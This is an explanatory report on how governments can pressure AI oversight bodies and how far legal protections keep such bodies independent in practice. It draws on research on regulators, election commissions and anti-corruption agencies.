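# Can AI oversight institutions stay independent under governments that dislike scrutiny?

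## What independence means for an oversight body

An oversight body is a public institution that examines powerful public or private actors and reports or acts on what it finds. Privacy regulators and election commissions are familiar examples. In recent years, legislators and researchers have proposed similar bodies for artificial intelligence (AI), and some governments have set them up. Their job is to test AI developers' models, inspect how those companies manage risk, or enforce rules on them. A government that creates such a body can usually also weaken it, and the body may eventually find something the government would prefer to keep quiet. "Independence" usually refers to whatever protects the body at that point, but people use the word for several different things.

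### On paper and in practice

Formal (de jure) independence is the protection from political control that the law gives a body, through clauses on matters such as the length of the head's term, the grounds for dismissal and the source of the budget. De facto independence is the degree to which a body in practice decides without political interference or fear of it. The fear matters as much as the interference, because a regulator may avoid subjects that would prompt its minister to intervene, even if the minister has never done so.

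In *The independence of regulatory authorities*, Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) say a body has de facto independence if it forms its own view of what it wants to do and can act on that view without outside restriction. Formal independence is set out in the body's statute, and researchers score it by coding the clauses. To judge de facto independence, they need evidence of conduct, such as how partisan the nominations are or how far politicians shape the body's internal organisation. A body can be more or less independent in practice than its statute suggests. A guide by Nic Cheeseman and Jørgen Elklit for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that supports democracy abroad, warns that many election commissions with "independent" in their names are not independent. *Are regulators the new men in black*, published in Risk & Regulation, points out that a regulator inside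 a ministry can be more independent than one separate from it.

An oversight body can lose its independence by serving the wishes of the government of the day (political capture) or of the firms it oversees (industry capture) instead of its mandate. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) sets a fairly strict test for industry capture, under which industry influence must have produced a policy outcome against the public interest. A weak rule that no company lobbied for is therefore not capture, and neither is lobbying that improves a rule. The paper's list of channels for influence includes donations and the prospect of a job, but also subtler ones, such as control over what officials know and the assumptions that officials and executives share because they come from the same circles.

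The term "political capture" should be used just as strictly. Ministers set policy, parliaments approve budgets, and both may criticise a regulator in public without capturing it. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016), based on a survey of 48 regulators in 26 countries, treats the distinction between due and undue influence as central to the debate.

An oversight body can be free of industry capture but subject to political capture, or the reverse. Suppose a country creates a Model Inspection Office. It is funded from general taxation and cannot hire anyone who has worked for a developer, but the technology minister can dismiss its director at will. In its first year the Office fines two developers. Then it discovers that an AI system the government uses to screen benefit claims wrongly rejects one applicant in ten. The minister hints that the director could be replaced, and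 the Office does not publish the finding. Suppose instead that the director has a fixed seven-year term and a budget that ministers cannot change, but half the inspectors are on loan from the largest developer and expect to return to it. This Office publishes the benefits finding within a week, but approves the developer's next model after only a cursory inspection.

Gilardi and Maggetti argue that an agency "cannot be a servant of two masters", so one that has little independence from politicians should have a good deal of independence from the firms it regulates. That holds when ministers and firms want different things, but it is less reassuring when the government is a large customer of the firms or regards them as a national asset. Both may then want the agency to keep quiet about the same things, and a compliant agency can satisfy both.

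### A government that dislikes scrutiny

Here, a government dislikes scrutiny if it gains from the oversight body's silence and has at least one way to put pressure on it. This definition uses the government's position because outsiders rarely have good evidence of what ministers think. Even a well-meaning cabinet meets both conditions if its flagship AI programme has gone wrong six months before an election.

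Governments that dislike scrutiny include elected ones as well as autocracies. *Independence in Electoral Management* (Joseph, 2021), a primer for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, gives the example of Canada, where Parliament in 2014 narrowed the election body's remit to investigate alleged campaign irregularities and restricted the chief electoral officer's freedom to speak publicly about anything other than voting procedures. Pressure on such bodies is not rare. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026*, which relies largely on ratings by country experts, records a substantial fall in the autonomy of election bodies in 28 countries between 2015 and 2025. It classifies the three countries it names as examples, Cambodia, Ivory Coast and Serbia, as electoral autocracies, but it also finds that checks on the executive are eroding in long-established democracies.

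### The levers of control

Levers of control are the ways a government influences an oversight body. Seven matter here, and some are much easier than others for an outsider to see in use.

The first is appointment. A government that chooses a sympathetic head may never need to give an order. The executive appoints the head of most regulators the OECD surveyed. Parliament does so in 15% of cases, and only eight regulators use a search committee to find a new chair. The public rarely learns whom the minister passed over. Requiring a large parliamentary majority does not always help. Joseph notes that Hungary's parliament chose its election commission by a two-thirds vote when the ruling coalition held two-thirds of the seats.

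The most visible way for a government to influence an oversight body is to fire its head. The usual defence is for-cause removal protection, a rule that the head can be removed only for stated reasons such as misconduct. But a government can get a similar effect more quietly by declining to renew a short term, and a head who hopes for renewal has a reason to please the government well before the term ends. This is an argument for a single fixed term, ideally longer than the electoral cycle.

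A government can gradually weaken an oversight body by cutting its budget. Less money means fewer investigations, and the government can nearly always cite austerity as the reason. The OECD found that 88% of its regulators receive their money one year at a time, which gives the government a chance to make cuts every year. Annual figures are usually public, but changes during the year are harder to follow. More than a quarter of regulators can face such changes without a vote in the legislature, according to The Regulatory Review's *Building Independent and Accountable Regulators* (2022).

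A government can weaken an oversight body by capping its hiring or slowing the approval of new staff. The body keeps all its powers but has too few people to use them, and from outside this looks like ordinary administration. The damage is greatest where the work, like AI testing, needs scarce specialists whom private firms also want.

A government can also amend the statute that sets the body's legal powers, to shrink its remit or remove its sanctions. This normally takes a public vote, and it requires the consent of every veto player, meaning any actor whose agreement is needed to change the law, such as a second chamber, coalition partner or constitutional court. Canada openly made such a change in 2014.

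A government can limit what an oversight body reports by restricting its access to information. It can exempt its security services from inspection, withhold clearances, or leave the body dependent on AI companies to share information voluntarily. The body knows what it is missing, but outsiders find out only if it complains publicly, which depends on permission to publish. Where a minister must approve a report before release, the minister can delay it or ask for changes, and outsiders may not know that the report exists.

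Governments have some reason to prefer less visible forms of pressure, which draw less criticism. Anyone who counts only dismissals and repealed statutes will therefore tend to underestimate the pressure on oversight bodies.

### Three families of older bodies

AI oversight bodies are young and their record is short. Three older families have been through more.

Data protection authorities enforce privacy law against companies and public agencies. In the European Union, their position rests on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *Independent supervisory authorities*, a page from Luxembourg's authority, the CNPD, reproduces the relevant chapter. Each authority must act with "complete independence", choose its own staff and have a separate public budget. Its members keep their posts unless they commit serious misconduct or no longer meet the conditions for the job. It can enter premises,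 demand data and ban a use of personal data. Governments resent these authorities because they oversee the governments' own enormous databases and comment on draft laws.

For *GDPR in practice* (2024), the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency conducted 70 interviews with staff of data protection authorities in all 27 member states. Some described public bodies that avoided consulting them out of fear or distrust. A few saw a risk to independence where the ministry that approves an authority's budget also runs many of the databases the authority should inspect. However, interviewees complained far more often about limited resources, and they reported direct political pressure less often than in the agency's earlier research. Like an AI regulator, these authorities oversee both firms and the state in a technical field where private employers compete for the same experts.

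Election commissions (or electoral management bodies) run or supervise elections. By Joseph's count, about 64% of countries give the job to a legally independent body. Some commissions have strong investigative powers. South Korea's, for example, can demand financial documents from public and private institutions, summon party representatives for questioning and impose fines. A government has reason to resent a commission, since an honest count can put it out of office. Commissions are comparable to AI bodies because the government has a direct stake in the finding, and the finding comes when it can do the most harm. An AI body would be in a similar position if its evaluation exposed a dangerous flaw in a model just before release, when the government had staked its reputation on that model. The comparison is limited because much of a commission's work is logistics, such as registering voters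 and staffing polling stations, and AI bodies do no similar work.

Anti-corruption agencies investigate bribery and abuse of office, often by the people who fund and appoint them. Article 36 of the UN Convention against Corruption, reproduced in Suprapdiono (2021), requires states to give these agencies the "necessary independence" to work without undue influence, but only "in accordance with the fundamental principles" of each state's legal system, which leaves states considerable discretion. In 2012 a group of 50 experts, including more than a dozen current and former agency heads, set out the conditions for independence in the 16 Jakarta Principles, according to the anti-corruption research centre U4. But the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2020) reported that half of the states examined in the convention's second round of reviews received a recommendation to strengthen their agencies'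 independence. Like AI inspectors, these agencies need evidence held by the people they are investigating, who may want to hide it.

Findings threaten officials more in some of the three fields than in others. An adverse privacy ruling embarrasses a ministry, while a corruption case can send a minister to prison. An AI body that examines only private companies probably poses a threat closer to that of a privacy regulator. The threat becomes more like that of an anti-corruption agency once the body examines the state's own use of AI.

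### Four kinds of AI body

An AI testing institute is a government body that evaluates AI models, usually by agreement with developers and without power to stop a release. It has few legal powers to lose, but it is vulnerable because companies can withdraw its access to their models and the government can block publication of its findings. The American testing centre, for example, ultimately answers to the White House.

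A regulator with legal powers can compel developers to comply rather than relying on their consent. The OECD defines a regulator as an entity authorised by statute to use legal tools such as licensing, inspection and enforcement. These powers also make a regulator a more tempting target for interference, because its decisions can cost companies money and delay projects the government favours.

A licensed private verifier is a private organisation that checks AI developers under a licence or designation from the state. American legislators call it an independent verification organisation. Gillian Hadfield, an academic quoted in the advocacy group Fathom's announcement of a Connecticut pilot programme, says that government sets the safety outcomes, licensed experts check whether companies meet them, and companies choose to take part. California enacted its own version on 9 September 2026. According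 to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until the start of 2028 to act on the selection and regulation of verifiers, which must then report every year to the agency and the legislature. Under a draft federal bill described by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the national government would license verifiers, and large developers would hire them as auditors.

The verifier does an oversight body's work and raises the same questions, although it is not strictly an oversight body because it is not a public institution. Ministers do not appoint its head or set its budget, which leaves fewer ways to pressure it, but a government that controls the licence can still threaten to withdraw it. Where the developer hires the verifier, industry capture becomes the more obvious danger.

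An international inspectorate is a body that several states create by agreement to examine sites, records or systems on their territory. The model people most often have in mind is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear material in member states. A single government usually cannot dismiss the head of such a body, but it can refuse inspectors visas, restrict which buildings they enter, or withhold its contribution to the budget.

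An inspectorate is normally one part of a verification regime, which is the set of rules, inspectors and technical tools that parties to an agreement use to check that the others are keeping it. Most regimes also rely on national technical means, which are a state's own ways of watching another state, such as satellites and intelligence. These don't require the consent of the state being watched, so a government that turns inspectors away can still be monitored.

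## What theory predicts about governments and their watchdogs

A government that creates an oversight body gives someone the means to embarrass it. Political scientists have several explanations for why governments do so anyway. A government's original reason for creating a body can also affect how long the body stays independent, because that reason may disappear.

### Promises that investors can believe

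Governments sometimes want to make a promise that they will later be tempted to break. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, retells an example from the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. A government does not want houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build flood defences there. People suspect that it will relent once there are homes to protect, so they build anyway, and the government then builds the defences.

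Investors face the same problem. A government that wants private companies to build power stations promises them favourable rules. But the companies cannot move a power station once they have built it, and the government may then be tempted to raise their taxes. Companies that expect this may never invest. The government can make its promise more believable by handing the decisions to a regulator it does not control. In this explanation, known as credible commitment, a government accepts a constraint because it gets something valuable in return.

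The explanation works best where investments are large and hard to reverse. In Gilardi's data on 17 Western European countries, regulators of electricity and telecommunications had about twice as much formal independence as regulators of food safety, medicines and the environment. Most proposed AI oversight is closer to food safety. AI companies sink large sums into data centres, but they mainly want protection from sudden new restrictions, which a body that publishes damaging findings about their models does not give them.

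Terry Moe, an American political scientist, thinks such accounts make institutions look more voluntary than they are. His *Power and Political Institutions* (2005) discusses seventeenth-century England, where kings struggled to borrow because nobody could make them repay. A stronger parliament and independent courts eventually made royal promises believable, which helped later monarchs raise money. But the kings of the time fiercely resisted these limits, and it took a revolution to impose them. A government may refuse a constraint even when the constraint would benefit it in the long run.

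### Insurance against losing office

Under the political uncertainty explanation, a party that expects to lose power has a different motive. It cannot stop its opponents from taking over the ministries, but it can assign a policy to a body they will struggle to control. Gilardi quotes an account of British telecommunications reform in which Conservative leaders wanted regulators that Labour could not easily capture.

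The insurance has a drawback, since an independent body also constrains the party that created it if that party returns to office. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) models two groups that compete repeatedly for power. Each can protect its programme from the other, but doing so makes the programme less effective. When one group wins most of the time, only the weaker group protects its programme, because the stronger one would have to accept a less effective programme year after year to guard against a rare defeat.

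De Figueiredo also asks when the groups would tolerate each other's programmes without legal protection. Suppose a group gets 1 in each period when only its own programme is running, 0 when only its rival's is, and β when both are. The winner of each election can scrap the rival's programme, but the rival will then retaliate whenever it holds power. Let γ be the group's chance of winning each election and δ the weight it gives to the next period relative to this one. For a group in power, tolerance is worth β/(1 − δ) in total, and scrapping is worth 1 + δγ/(1 − δ). The group will therefore tolerate its rival's programme only if β is at least 1 − δ(1 − γ).

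With δ at 0.9, two evenly matched groups tolerate each other if β is at least 0.55. A group that wins nine elections in ten tolerates its rival only if β is at least 0.91, so it must lose almost nothing by sharing. A dominant party thus has little reason to protect its own agencies or spare those its opponents built.

A watchdog also fails as insurance if the next government can abolish it. Moe argues that new laws are hard to pass in the United States because many actors can veto them, so a coalition too weak to create an agency may still be able to save it. In a parliamentary system, the majority usually controls both government and legislature, so a new government can repeal an agency's statute much more easily.

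### Bodies that outsiders ask for

Some governments create an oversight body because a lender, the European Union or a treaty partner requires one in exchange for something the government wants. Such pressure helped bring about the anti-corruption agencies of Indonesia and Ukraine. Outsiders can easily check whether a law exists, but they have more trouble telling whether the head of the new agency could safely investigate a minister. The government's easiest response is to create a token body that meets the condition and does little else.

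Election commissions offer some evidence of this gap. Langford, Schiel and Wilson (2021), in *The Rise of Electoral Management Bodies*, report that only about 53% of states with a formally independent commission meet a set of standards for free and fair elections. The rest don't all have token commissions, because a country can also fall short by calling a snap election that leaves too little time to prepare. Drawing on research in Africa, they add that a commission is less likely to be autonomous if one party dominated its design. Outsiders may therefore achieve more by joining the negotiations over a body's powers than by only demanding that it exist.

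Governments could also create token AI bodies because such bodies are in fashion. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eleven of the twenty had an AI safety institute or equivalent, but none had tasked it with monitoring breaches of AI prohibitions. This fits the prediction of token bodies, but a more innocent explanation could be that governments prefer to leave enforcement to existing courts, police and market surveillance authorities.

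### Opponents who help write the law

Moe's best-known argument is that opponents of a new agency who cannot block the bill use bargaining over its details to design the agency to fail. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, graduate students' notes on a chapter Moe published in 1989, these opponents want politicians to be able to direct the agency through appointments. They also want rights to present evidence, appeal and delay, and a requirement that the agency justify its decisions with "objective" assessments of the consequences.

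The agency's supporters also cause problems, because they fear that their opponents will one day run it and so write into the statute rigid rules that they would never choose on technical grounds. One of Moe's examples is the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces workplace safety. Labour groups burdened it with awkward procedures meant to force it to act, while business groups secured a fragmented structure, with a separate research institute. De Figueiredo, summarising Moe, says that the concessions to business crippled the agency.

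Most of these demands are reasonable on their own. A company accused of releasing a dangerous model should be able to appeal, and an AI regulator should consider the cost of its rules. An appeals clause in an AI bill is therefore poor evidence of sabotage. A combination of these restrictions is stronger evidence. Whether or not its opponents meant to weaken it, an AI body would cause them little trouble if the minister could dismiss its director, it could test models only with the developer's consent, and it had to wait out a long appeal before publishing anything.

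A president can avoid this bargaining by creating an agency without the legislature, and Howell and Lewis (2002) found that American presidents often do so when they cannot persuade Congress. Such an agency has no statute for its allies to defend. Britain's AI testing institute also has no legislative basis, and its mandate shifted twice in 15 months, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

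### Autonomy that agencies earn

Some agencies become hard to control even though the law gives them little protection. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter, 2001) describes how Gifford Pinchot, chief forester in the US Department of Agriculture, won control of the national forest reserves in 1905 against the wishes of the Speaker of the House. Pinchot then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that the law had never mentioned. Much of the press believed his bureau had unrivalled expertise, and its supporters ranged from the Sierra Club to ranchers' organisations. The Interior Department, which lost the forests, had plenty of formal authority but was politically weak.

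Carpenter concludes that autonomy depends more on leverage than on formal power. Politicians defer to an agency when people believe it does something valuable that nobody else can, and when its supporters are too varied for any one party to dismiss. Carpenter and Krause (2012), in *Reputation and Public Administration*, define an agency's reputation as the beliefs that multiple audiences hold about its capacities, intentions, history and mission.

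An AI testing institute could build this kind of reputation. If insurers, hospitals and foreign governments all relied on its evaluations, a minister who suppressed one would anger people well beyond the AI safety community. But reputations take time to build. Harvey Wiley, a chemist in the same department as Pinchot, campaigned for twenty years before Congress passed a national food and drug law in 1906. An AI institute's best work may also be hard to see, because the accidents it prevents go unnoticed.

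Carpenter's theory may apply less well to national security. Carpenter left military and diplomatic agencies out of the study because the president has more constitutional authority in foreign policy. An AI institute that does mostly classified work would have a further difficulty because it could not show potential allies its findings.

### A small model of interference

A simple model helps to put these explanations together. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. A government interferes with an oversight body when

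S > K + qC

Here S is what the government gains from silence, and K is the legal and procedural burden of interfering. The chance that courts, parliament, the press or foreign partners react is q, and the government loses C if they do.

Suppose S is 10, C is 20 and K is 2. The government interferes whenever q is below 0.4. If reformers add for-cause removal protection and a multi-year budget to the statute, and K rises to 6, the government interferes only when q is below 0.2. The table gives the expected loss from interfering, K + qC, which the government compares with its gain of 10.

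| Chance of a reaction (q) | Weak statute (K = 2) | Better statute (K = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4: interferes | 8: interferes |
| 0.3 | 8: interferes | 12: holds back |
| 0.5 | 12: holds back | 16: holds back |

The better statute changes the outcome only when q is 0.3. When q is 0.1, so few people would react that the government would accept the extra legal trouble. When q is 0.5, the likely reaction deters the government even under the weak statute. Legal protection helps where someone else would react, but it is rarely enough on its own. If nobody would react, K would have to reach 10 to deter the government. Even K depends partly on other people, because a government can break a for-cause rule with little consequence if no court will enforce it.

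A government can also choose the form of interference with the lowest total cost. Dismissing the director might have a K of 6 and a q of 0.5, for a total cost of 16. Slowing the approval of new staff might have a K of 1 and a q of 0.1, for a total of 3. Slower hiring might silence the body less, with a benefit of perhaps 5 instead of 10, but the benefit would still exceed the cost. A statute that protects only against dismissal therefore leaves the body exposed to other kinds of interference.

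*The Same, But Different* (Gilardi 2007) discusses political scientist Susanne Lohmann's argument that politicians can influence central bankers just by threatening to revoke the bank's independence, provided they could easily carry out the threat. A low K makes such threats more believable.

### Predictions for AI oversight

Each explanation affects different terms in the model. A government that needs investors or treaty partners faces a high C because they may leave if it breaks its promise. A party that fears losing office has a reason to write a statute with a high K, while the agency's opponents try to keep K low. An agency's good reputation raises both q and C, because more people notice interference and more of them care. For a body created to satisfy a lender, C may fall sharply once the government has received the money.

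A ruling party that does not expect to lose power has no need for insurance. De Figueiredo's example is Japan, where the Liberal Democrats governed continuously from 1955 until the early 1990s. A strong AI regulator would mainly constrain such a party itself, so the party is likely to create one only under pressure from the public or from abroad. If its long rule has also given it influence over courts and broadcasters, q will be low, and even a well-drafted statute may not help much. Conditions are best for a strong AI statute when a government may soon lose office, is unlikely to return quickly, and has successors who cannot easily repeal the law.

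A perceived race with a rival state makes interference more attractive. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how officials and companies in the United States and China use the rivalry to argue against regulation. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation after supporters warned of losing to China, although it never became law. If ministers think a critical report would slow the country's developers, S rises. If voters and legislators agree, q and C fall. If S rises to 14 and C falls to 12, q must be at least two-thirds to prevent interference even with the better statute, up from 0.2 before.

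Abiri thinks the race argument is wrong, because technical leads disappear within months and weaker safeguards leave every country less secure. That may well be right, but governments that believe the argument will still act on it. Even so, a government may narrow an AI oversight body's remit to security rather than abolish it, because it values tests for cyberattack risks or evaluations of a rival's models.

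The credible commitment explanation is more encouraging when applied between states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a state which restrains only its own developers weakens its own industry and may still face hazards from other countries' AI systems. Each state therefore has a reason to admit inspectors if its rivals will do the same. The arrangement should last as long as each government cares more about its rivals' compliance than about its own freedom to break the rules.

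Oversight of a government's own use of AI can also, in theory, help a later government abuse it. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) models a government that adopts AI for administrative decisions, along with standard procedures for checking them, and then hands both to a successor who may be hostile to democracy. Detailed procedures make blatant abuse easier to catch, but the successor can also learn from them exactly what will pass review. An official who wanted to target political opponents could revise each case until the system approved it, without having to persuade many human colleagues who might refuse or leak. Peterson finds that, past a certain point, making the checks more standardised and auditable can increase the danger. Peterson does not reject such checks but argues that governments also need to limit insiders' ability to probe them.

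### Questions that theory leaves open

Theorists disagree about whether veto players make governments more or less likely to create independent bodies. Some argue that independence means little without veto players, because a government could take it back at will. Others argue that veto players already keep policy stable, so an independent body is unnecessary. Gilardi's 2007 comparison of Western European countries supports both views. Central banks tend to be more independent where there are many veto players, while regulators tend to be less so. Governments at greater risk of losing office also tend to have more independent regulators and less independent central banks. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference, so it is hard to say which pattern AI bodies would follow.

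The model also assumes that the government has to interfere to keep evaluators quiet, but it may not have to if they already share its outlook. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that disclosure and recusal can manage evaluators' financial conflicts of interest, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. The paper leaves open when such conflicts sway evaluators and what would prevent it.

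Finally, theory does not supply numerical values. Ministers and regulators don't know q in advance and may misjudge it. A minister who expects a day of bad headlines may dismiss a director and face mass protests instead, or a director may suppress a report for fear of a minister who would have done nothing.

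## What statistical studies find about independence in law and in practice

Theory suggests that a good statute protects an oversight body mainly where courts, voters or coalition partners would object to interference. Political scientists have tested parts of this idea by scoring many bodies separately on legal protection and independence in practice, then checking whether bodies with stronger legal protection are also more independent in practice. The results depend heavily on how they assign the scores.

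### Scoring a statute

Many studies of regulators use an index that Gilardi published in 2002. It consists of 21 questions about an agency's statute, in five groups: the position of the agency's head, the position of its board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and organisation, and its powers. Each answer scores between 0 and 1. For example, a statute that limits the head to one term scores 1, one that allows a second term scores 0.5, and one that allows more scores 0. The index is the average of the five group averages.

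Consider again the invented Model Inspection Office. Suppose the minister appoints its director and board for a single seven-year term but can dismiss them at will. They may not hold other public posts, and the law requires them to be independent. The Office sends annual reports to government and parliament for information only, and nobody but a court can overturn its decisions. All its money comes from a grant that ministers control, but it chooses its own staff and structure. No other body regulates AI models. With slightly simplified scoring, the result looks like this:

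| Group | Score for each clause | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Length of term 1, appointment 0, dismissal 0, other posts 1, renewal 1, required independence 1 | 0.67 |
| Board | Same as director | 0.67 |
| Government and parliament | Stated independence 1, reports to government 0.67, reports to parliament 0.67, overruling 1 | 0.83 |
| Finances and organisation | Source of money 0, budget control 0, structure 1, staffing 1 | 0.50 |
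| Powers | Sole regulator 1 | 1.00 |
| **Whole index** | | **0.73** |

The Office scores 0.73 even though the minister can dismiss all its leaders. If the minister could not dismiss them, the score would rise only to 0.80. If the Office kept its protections but became purely advisory, its score would fall to 0.53, because powers make up an entire group in the index. The index therefore gives much more weight to the Office's powers than to whether the minister can dismiss its leaders.

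Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, object to this mixing of powers with independence, since an agency may use narrow powers freely or use wide powers as the minister wishes. They also object to how such indices treat silence in the law. If a statute does not mention whether the agency's head may hold another government post, Gilardi's index gives the same score as if the statute allowed it, but the drafters may have thought the answer too obvious to write down. Finally, the weights and the even spacing of the scores are arbitrary. Allowing a third term may harm independence little more than allowing a second, since a head who has already served twice may be ready to retire.

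Hanretty and Koop surveyed regulators around the world and analysed 175 of them to find out which questions belonged in the index. They used a method from educational testing, treating the agencies as candidates and the clauses of their statutes as exam questions. Examiners use this method to find questions that separate strong candidates from weak ones. If strong candidates do no better than weak ones on a question, it probably tests something else.

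The four questions that failed the test were about who appoints the agency's head, who appoints its board, reporting to the legislature, and whether the agency was the only regulator in its field. Agencies with leaders chosen by the executive tended, if anything, to have stronger legal protection in other respects. Hanretty and Koop had doubted from the start that appointment by parliament was a safeguard. A cabinet with a parliamentary majority can get its candidates approved, and if the parties divide the seats among themselves, each may choose a loyalist.

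The low weight on appointment clauses does not show that appointments are unimportant. The method shows which clauses tend to appear together in statutes, not which ones protect an agency from its minister. Clauses on funding, budget control and staffing also received very low weights, yet a minister can certainly hurt an agency by withholding its money. Hanretty and Koop suggest that the method of appointment may affect independence in practice.

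The revised index changes one result that bears on the insurance theory. With the original scores, formal independence rises with a government's risk of losing office but falls again when the risk is very high, supposedly because parties that expect to return to office soon see little point in limiting their own power. This fall disappears with the revised scores, so there is less reason to think that frequent changes of government discourage strong statutes.

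### Measuring independence in practice

Researchers can assess independence in law by reading statutes, but independence in practice is harder to observe because a regulator who drops an inquiry to avoid annoying the minister is unlikely to leave a record of it. Studies of practice therefore rely on indirect signs, known as proxies.

Two common proxies for independence in practice come from research on central banks. Turnover is one divided by the average number of years an agency's heads stay in the job. Political vulnerability is the share of changes of government that are followed within six months by a change of agency head. Suppose an agency has had five heads in twenty years. Its turnover is 0.25. If the government changed four times in that period, and a new head arrived within six months after only one of those changes, its vulnerability is also 0.25.

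Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, calculated both figures for 87 Western European regulators. Average turnover was 0.19, so heads typically stayed a little over five years. Average vulnerability was 0.09. They found few outright dismissals. More heads resigned after a political dispute, and still more left because the government declined to reappoint them. In Portugal, for example, the chairman of the competition authority lost the post after clashing with ministers over tough measures against former state-owned utilities. Turnover can capture a case like this, which a count of dismissals would miss.

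The main weakness of turnover as a measure of independence is that an obedient head may stay as long as an independent one. Hanretty and Koop looked for signs of this among the 26 heads in their data who had served at least twelve years. Eighteen of them ran agencies with a vulnerability of zero, and the biographies of the others did not suggest subservience. Gordon Borrie, for instance, led Britain's Office of Fair Trading for sixteen years, mostly under Conservative governments, and later joined the House of Lords as a Labour peer.

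This is fairly reassuring for Western Europe, where rival parties take turns in office, but less so for a country where one party governs for decades. Political vulnerability would be meaningless there because the government never changes, and low turnover might mean only that the ruling party was satisfied.

Researchers can also check whether a government's appointees have ties to its party. This can reveal control through appointments that measuring turnover would miss. But party ties are an imperfect sign of obedience. Jens Kampmann, a former Social Democrat, headed Denmark's environmental regulator for much of the 1980s under a Conservative-led government. His background would have been more worrying under a Social Democratic government.

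Researchers often use expert ratings to measure the independence of election commissions. *Getting away with foul play?* (Birch and Van Ham, 2017) uses a rating from the V-Dem Institute, which asks country experts whether the commission has enough autonomy from the government to apply election rules impartially. The experts choose one of five answers, and a statistical model combines them into a single score.

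An expert can consider threats and favours that don't appear in staffing records. But experts who have just watched a rigged election may conclude that the commission was weak, whatever happened inside it. Scores for commission autonomy and clean elections would then correlate partly because of how experts assign them. The ratings can also lag behind events, because the V-Dem Institute scores its election indicators only in years with a national election. If a government took over its commission a year after one election, the score might not change until the next.

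### Regulators in Western Europe

Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, compared 16 Western European regulators using fuzzy-set analysis, a method that suits small samples. It scores how far each agency belongs to a group, rather than sorting agencies into independent and dependent ones. An agency might score 0.8 for formal independence but only 0.3 for independence in practice. Such a case counts against the idea that legal protection is sufficient for independence in practice, and one with the opposite scores counts against its being necessary.

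Maggetti found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. The decisive conditions included the agency's age, the number of veto players in the country and the agency's membership of European networks of regulators.

Statutes may still be useful. Seat belts are neither necessary nor sufficient for surviving a car crash, but they save many lives. To find out whether statutes help on average, researchers need a larger sample and a different method.

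In a 2012 study, Hanretty and Koop traced the careers of 321 heads of 87 regulators in 17 countries, in fields ranging from competition to food safety. They combined turnover and vulnerability into a single score for de facto independence, which ran from about −2 to 1.9. They then estimated how this score changed with formal independence, measured by their revised index, while controlling for factors such as the number of veto players and a World Bank measure of the rule of law.

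The table multiplies each of their estimates by one standard deviation, which is a typical difference between agencies in the sample.

| Factor | Estimated effect of one unit | One standard deviation | Effect of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal independence | 1.12 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Rule of law | 1.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Veto players | 0.17 | 1.40 | 0.24 |

All three effects are statistically significant. A typical improvement in the statute helps about as much as a typical increase in the number of veto players. A typical improvement in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, helps more than twice as much as a typical improvement in the statute.

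Hanretty and Koop illustrate this with Greece's financial markets regulator, which scored about 2.25 points below its German counterpart. The Greek government elected in 2004 had replaced the regulator's entire board. Moving from the weakest statute in the sample to the strongest would add only about 1.1 points. The Greek regulator would overtake the German one only if it had one of the strongest statutes in the sample and Greece became as law-abiding as Norway.

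The effect of formal independence in Hanretty and Koop's study depends on how they define vulnerability. When they counted changes of agency head within nine or twelve months of a new government, instead of six, the effect narrowly missed even a lenient test of statistical significance. They also averaged each agency's record over many years, so a short period of intense pressure could disappear in the average.

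The simple correlation between formal and de facto independence was only 0.03, practically zero. The link appeared only after adjusting for the other factors. One likely explanation is that stronger statutes were more common where other conditions were worse for independence, so the two effects cancelled out in the raw figures. Countries where governments have long left regulators alone may not have put that practice into law. Hanretty and Koop note that statutes in Commonwealth countries often give ministers broad powers that the drafters do not expect them to use regularly.

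The study also found no sign that governments interfere more in areas they care about, which seems to contradict the idea that they interfere when they have more to gain. But the researchers measured the political importance of the ministry linked to each agency, not of the agency's own work. An AI regulator attached to a minor ministry could suddenly become very important to the prime minister.

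All 17 countries were established democracies, and the agencies mainly regulated companies. Hanretty and Koop expect the rule of law to matter in newer democracies too. They cite research, also based on turnover, that found Latin American regulators less independent on average than Western European ones. It is harder to say how well the results apply to a body that investigates the government itself.

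### Election commissions around the world

Election commissions are a tougher test because governments have more at stake. Birch and Van Ham studied 1,047 national elections held under 156 electoral regimes between 1990 and 2012. They scored the integrity of each election from 0 to 4, based on expert ratings of problems such as vote buying, intimidation, violence and ballot-stuffing.

Birch and Van Ham had information on the legal status of electoral commissions in 151 countries. The commission was legally independent in 102 of them, the government ran elections itself in 25, and 24 had a mixed system. On average, elections were cleaner where the government ran them. After adjusting for other factors, they found that legal independence had no significant effect on how clean elections were.

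De facto independence had a strong effect. Moving from the least autonomous commission to the most autonomous raised election integrity by about 1.3 points. The estimate compares each country with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries, such as colonial history, cannot explain it. The commission's capacity to do its work also mattered, even after allowing for its autonomy. James, Loeber and colleagues (2019), in *Who runs elections and how can they be improved?*, likewise conclude that organisational independence matters but that many commissions also need more resources and better working conditions.

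The finding on legal independence is less reliable because of how Birch and Van Ham measured it. They took each commission's legal status from a single source published in 2006 and applied it to every election in the period. If a country created an independent commission in 2004, they counted its elections in the 1990s as having one too. Their measure also distinguishes only three types of commission, so a commission with a secure budget and protected members counts the same as one with neither.

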